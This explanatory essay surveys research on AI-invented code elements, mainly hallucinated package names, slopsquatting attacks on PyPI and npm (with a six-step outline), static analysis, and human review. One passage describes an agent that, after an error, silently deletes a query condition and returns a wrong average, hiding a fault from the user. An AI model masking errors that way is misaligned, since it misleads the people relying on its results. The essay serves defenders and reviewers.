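*Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025) argues that an invented function or library does less harm than any other hallucination. The code fails as soon as someone runs it, and the error message names what is missing. The programmer can then fix the code or pass the message back to the model. A coding agent, which writes and runs code in a loop, does this by itself. An invented fact in an essay produces no error, so a reader has to notice it and look it up. Willison worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, and advises programmers to test everything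 by hand.

He was replying to developers who had lost confidence in these models after finding an invented method in their code. They might reasonably suspect that a model that makes up one name has also made up things that are harder to spot. Security researchers raise a separate objection that installing an invented package doesn't fail if an attacker has already registered its name.

Most of the evidence comes from well-formed requests for Python and JavaScript code, so it is indirect for both SQL and malformed input.

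### How often models invent packages

Python programmers usually download packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in the two languages. They took package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages the code or the task required. They checked these names against lists of every package on the two registries. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

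The researchers also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases, and in 39% it never came back. Settings that stopped the models from choosing improbable tokens did not reduce the rate. Many of these names therefore seem to be likely answers for the model rather than chance results of sampling.

Spracklen and colleagues chose their models in January 2024, so those models are now old. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. These models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their responses contained at least one invented name. The lowest rate, 3.63%, was close to the 3.59% of the best model in 2024.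 DeepSeek's open model now has a rate similar to those of the commercial models. The comparison across years is approximate because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists.

A program that looks for invented packages by reading import statements can flag correct code. Code that uses the image library Pillow contains `import PIL`, so the program may report `PIL` as invented because the package has a different name. Churilov's earlier versions contained this kind of error. Removing such names and checking the rest against the live registries lowered every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

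Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Adding retrieved reference material to the prompt lowered the rate to 11.5%.

### From an invented name to an attack

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that people who install it get the attacker's code. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced the term in April 2025. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering likely misspellings. The attack has six steps:

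1. The attacker asks one or more models for code and collects the names of packages that don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of these names.
3. A developer later asks the same model, or a similar one, for code.
4. The model writes code that uses the invented name.
5. The developer runs the install command, and the registry delivers the attacker's package.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

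Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Churilov estimates that collecting invented package names on the scale of his study costs about $1,160. All five models in the study invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The registries' rules do block some of those names.

Models kept telling people to install a package called `huggingface-cli`, although the real tool of that name comes in a package called `huggingface_hub`. As a test, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, published a harmless package under the invented name. Willison (2024) reports that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 and notes that the downloads may not have come from generated code. There is better evidence that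 Alibaba repeated the mistake. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes how the company included the wrong command in its installation instructions for a project called GraphTranslator.

An invented package name can also spread by copying. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) gives the example of `react-codeshift`, apparently a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. A researcher at Aikido Security found the name in AI-written instructions for coding agents, which had been copied into 237 GitHub repositories. The researcher registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and the package then began to receive downloads.

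Fewer real attacks are known. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, which Koi Security reported in October 2025, as one of the first large public campaigns to fit the pattern. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names his models invented within about six months. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. He didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers and defenders also reserve names. His models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that had carried malware before the registries took them down.

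These figures give a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose 3% of responses contain an invented name and every name is equally likely to appear. If only the one confirmed package is dangerous, about 13 responses in a million name a malicious package. If all 25 are dangerous, about 330 in a million do. A company whose agents handle 10,000 such requests a day would encounter a malicious package about once a week in the first case and three times a day in the second, so a risk that is negligible for one person's request may still matter to an organisation. The real figure could be higher or lower because some names recur far more than others.

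### Why a registry lookup proves less than a schema lookup

The obvious precaution is to check that a package exists before installing it. The same check works well for columns because only people with permission can change a schema, but it is less reliable for packages, since anyone can add a name to a public registry.

| | Database schema | Public package registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add a name | people with permission | anyone with an email address |
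| If the name is there | the column is real, though perhaps the wrong one | somebody has published something under that name |
| If the name is missing | the query will normally fail | installation fails today, but an attacker could register the name tomorrow |

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call it a dangerous misconception that checking names against a list of existing packages can fully prevent attacks that exploit hallucinated packages. A hallucinated name passes the check if an attacker has already registered it. The attacker can also write convincing documentation for the package, which might fool a developer who investigates further.

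The wrong package can also pass a lookup when there is no attacker. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented names, and all four were on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend when the developer needs `tabula-py` to extract tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012.

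Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to measure how often models that people can run on their own computers invent package names. They sent 300 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, about a third of them designed to provoke inventions, and passed its failures to a larger Llama model. Their detector flagged 179 package names, half of which were already on PyPI.

That half is probably an overestimate. `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 registered names (counting repeats), and correct code that uses Pillow would contain it. Without `pil`, the share falls to 38%. Several other flagged names, such as `faiss` and `skimage`, are also used to import real packages. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they didn't audit the names one by one.

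Raj and Sahu trained a classifier to judge packages that do exist, using details such as the number of listed maintainers and whether there was a link to GitHub. A simple rule using only those two details worked just as well. They didn't test it against an attacker who fills in the details convincingly.

### What static analysis can catch

Code that uses a real package can still call a function the package doesn't have. Static analysis checks code for such mistakes without running it. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested it on Python code written by six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Between 8.1% and 40% of responses used library features that don't exist. Static analysis tools caught 14% to 85% of these hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark.

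The researchers also examined 600 failures by hand and estimated that a better tool could catch at most 77% of them on DS-1000 (a set of data-science problems), 70.5% on ODEX and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. The highest detection rate, 85%, exceeds these limits because tools sometimes flagged faulty code for the wrong reason. In the DS-1000 sample, they flagged 57% of the hallucinations but identified the actual problem in only 38%.

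The simplest tools did best on missing packages and functions, which they could look up. Other faults were harder to detect, for several reasons:

- **Changing types.** A Python value can change type as the program runs, for example from a table to a single column. The tools often lose track of this, although better ones could follow more of it.
- **Incomplete library descriptions.** The NumPy function `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list. The description that the tools rely on omits this, so they accept a list of pairs.
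- **Dependence on the data.** Code may fail because a column mixes numbers and text. A tool that never opens the data can't know this.
- **Unclear requests.** If a request mentions a "dataset" without giving its format, the model has to guess, and the code may fail when the test uses another format.

Unclear inputs or outputs accounted for 37% of the sampled failures on ODEX and 34% on BigCodeBench, but only 1% on DS-1000, where the questions are longer. It is a little unfair to call these failures hallucinations, since the request left out something the model needed. Analyzing the code alone would not expose them, just as it would not expose the guessed department number.

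### Loud and silent faults

How much an invented element matters depends largely on whether it causes a visible error or fails silently, and on whether anyone is there to notice. Willison's argument holds when the error is visible and a programmer is there to see it. An invented package name causes a visible error only until somebody registers a package under that name. Even in tests built around impossible requests, Dasu and colleagues found that 43% of hallucinations were false claims attached to code that ran.

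Suppose someone asks for the average salary of employees who joined this year, and the `employees` table contains only the four people listed earlier. It has no joining dates. These are three possible outcomes:

| What the system does | Condition in the query | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a column | `WHERE hire_date >= '2026-01-01'` | an error naming `hire_date` |
| Treats high ID numbers as recent arrivals | `WHERE id > 2` | 59,000 |
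| Invents the column, reads the error and tries again without the condition | none | 57,750 |

The 59,000 is more dangerous than the error, just as output B was more dangerous than output A. In the last case, the agent turned a visible fault into a hidden one. It removed the error, which was the only sign that the table couldn't answer the question, and returned 57,750, the average for all four employees. A better agent would have reported that the joining dates were missing.

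A repair experiment by Miranda-Pena and colleagues shows how often something similar happens in general code. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to fix programs that had failed to run, and gave it the error from each one. The table shows the results for programs that GPT-4 had written. The shares of correct programs are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Benchmark | Ran at the first attempt | Share of these that were correct | Ran only after repair | Share of these that were correct |
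|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 76.8% | 62% | 8.5% | 19% |
| BigCodeBench | 79.6% | 58% | 3.0% | 40% |
| ODEX | 57.0% | 62% | 10.5% | 76% |

On DS-1000, about four in five of the repaired programs ran but were still wrong. An agent that stopped as soon as the error disappeared would have accepted them all. But on ODEX, the repaired programs were correct more often than programs that ran on the first attempt.

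The results give mixed support to the suspicion that one invention is a sign of others. On DS-1000, a failure was a strong warning about the rest of the program, but on ODEX it wasn't. The failures also included errors of every kind, not just inventions, and harder questions may have caused both the crashes and the wrong answers. Spracklen and colleagues found that the models with the lowest package hallucination rates also scored highest on a test of code quality. A high rate of invention is therefore a fair reason to trust a model less, but a single invented name is weaker evidence about the rest of a program.

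Results on DS-1000 also support Willison's main worry. Of GPT-4's first attempts, 23% failed to run and 29% ran but were wrong, so someone who checked only whether the code ran would have missed more than half of the faulty programs. GPT-4 is an old model, and the balance may have changed since.

### Who notices the fault

The evidence on human review is thin. The wrong command in Alibaba's instructions and the copies of `react-codeshift` suggest that people pass on generated text without trying it. Spracklen and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI assistance led to less secure code and gave developers a false sense of security. Twenty-four computer science students gave Raj and Sahu's detector an average score of 4.4 out of 5, but the students were peers of one of the researchers, and the survey measured satisfaction rather than whether they caught more invented elements.

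Models can do some of the checking. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were valid, three were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented. But a model may still write a name that it could recognise as its own invention if asked, which is consistent with the earlier evidence of warning signals that don't affect the output.

Retrying was less effective. In Raj and Sahu's test, 114 of the 300 requests triggered another attempt by the same model, which fixed only 28. The larger Llama model then fixed 14 of the 85 requests passed to it, and often repeated the smaller model's invented names. The system also raised the temperature on each retry, which makes output more random. Spracklen and colleagues had found that higher temperatures make models invent more, so a different retry method might work better. Raj and Sahu suggest using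 a second model from another family, but didn't test this.

A model reviewing code may also miss a larger share of faulty programs when a stronger model wrote them. On DS-1000, o3-mini caught 73% of the faulty programs written by Gemma2 2B, a small model, but only 43% of those written by GPT-4.

When an agent can install packages without asking, nobody gets the chance to question an unfamiliar name. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers exploited names invented by popular AI assistants to run their own code on someone else's machine (remote code execution). This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often criminals succeed.

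### What a user can rely on

How far to trust generated code depends on the kind of element and on which checks someone has actually made.

| Element | Useful check | What the user can then rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Table or column | compare it with the current schema | it exists, though it may be the wrong one |
| Package | find the install name in the project's official documentation, then check the publisher and release history | it is probably the intended package, though not necessarily a safe one |
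| Function or parameter | run static analysis, then run the code on test data | the call works in the cases tested |
| Filter, value, join or ordering | match each one to a part of the question, and ask the user about any that don't match | nothing obvious is unrequested, if the reviewer is careful |
| Number in the result | recalculate a small case by hand or compare it with a trusted total | large errors are unlikely, but small ones may remain |

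Developers need to check packages before installing them, because a malicious package can run code during installation. Spracklen and colleagues recommend that a person approve every new package and that developers pin its hash, a fingerprint of the file, so that later installations can't silently fetch a different one. Some companies also keep a registry of approved packages. Because only authorised people can add names to it, checking a package against the registry has much of the reliability of a schema lookup, but its safety still depends on how well those people inspect each package.

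If an agent wrote the code, the user should also see what it changed after each error. Replacing `hire_date` with a column that records the same thing is a repair, but the agent should ask before deleting the condition, because that changes the question the query answers.
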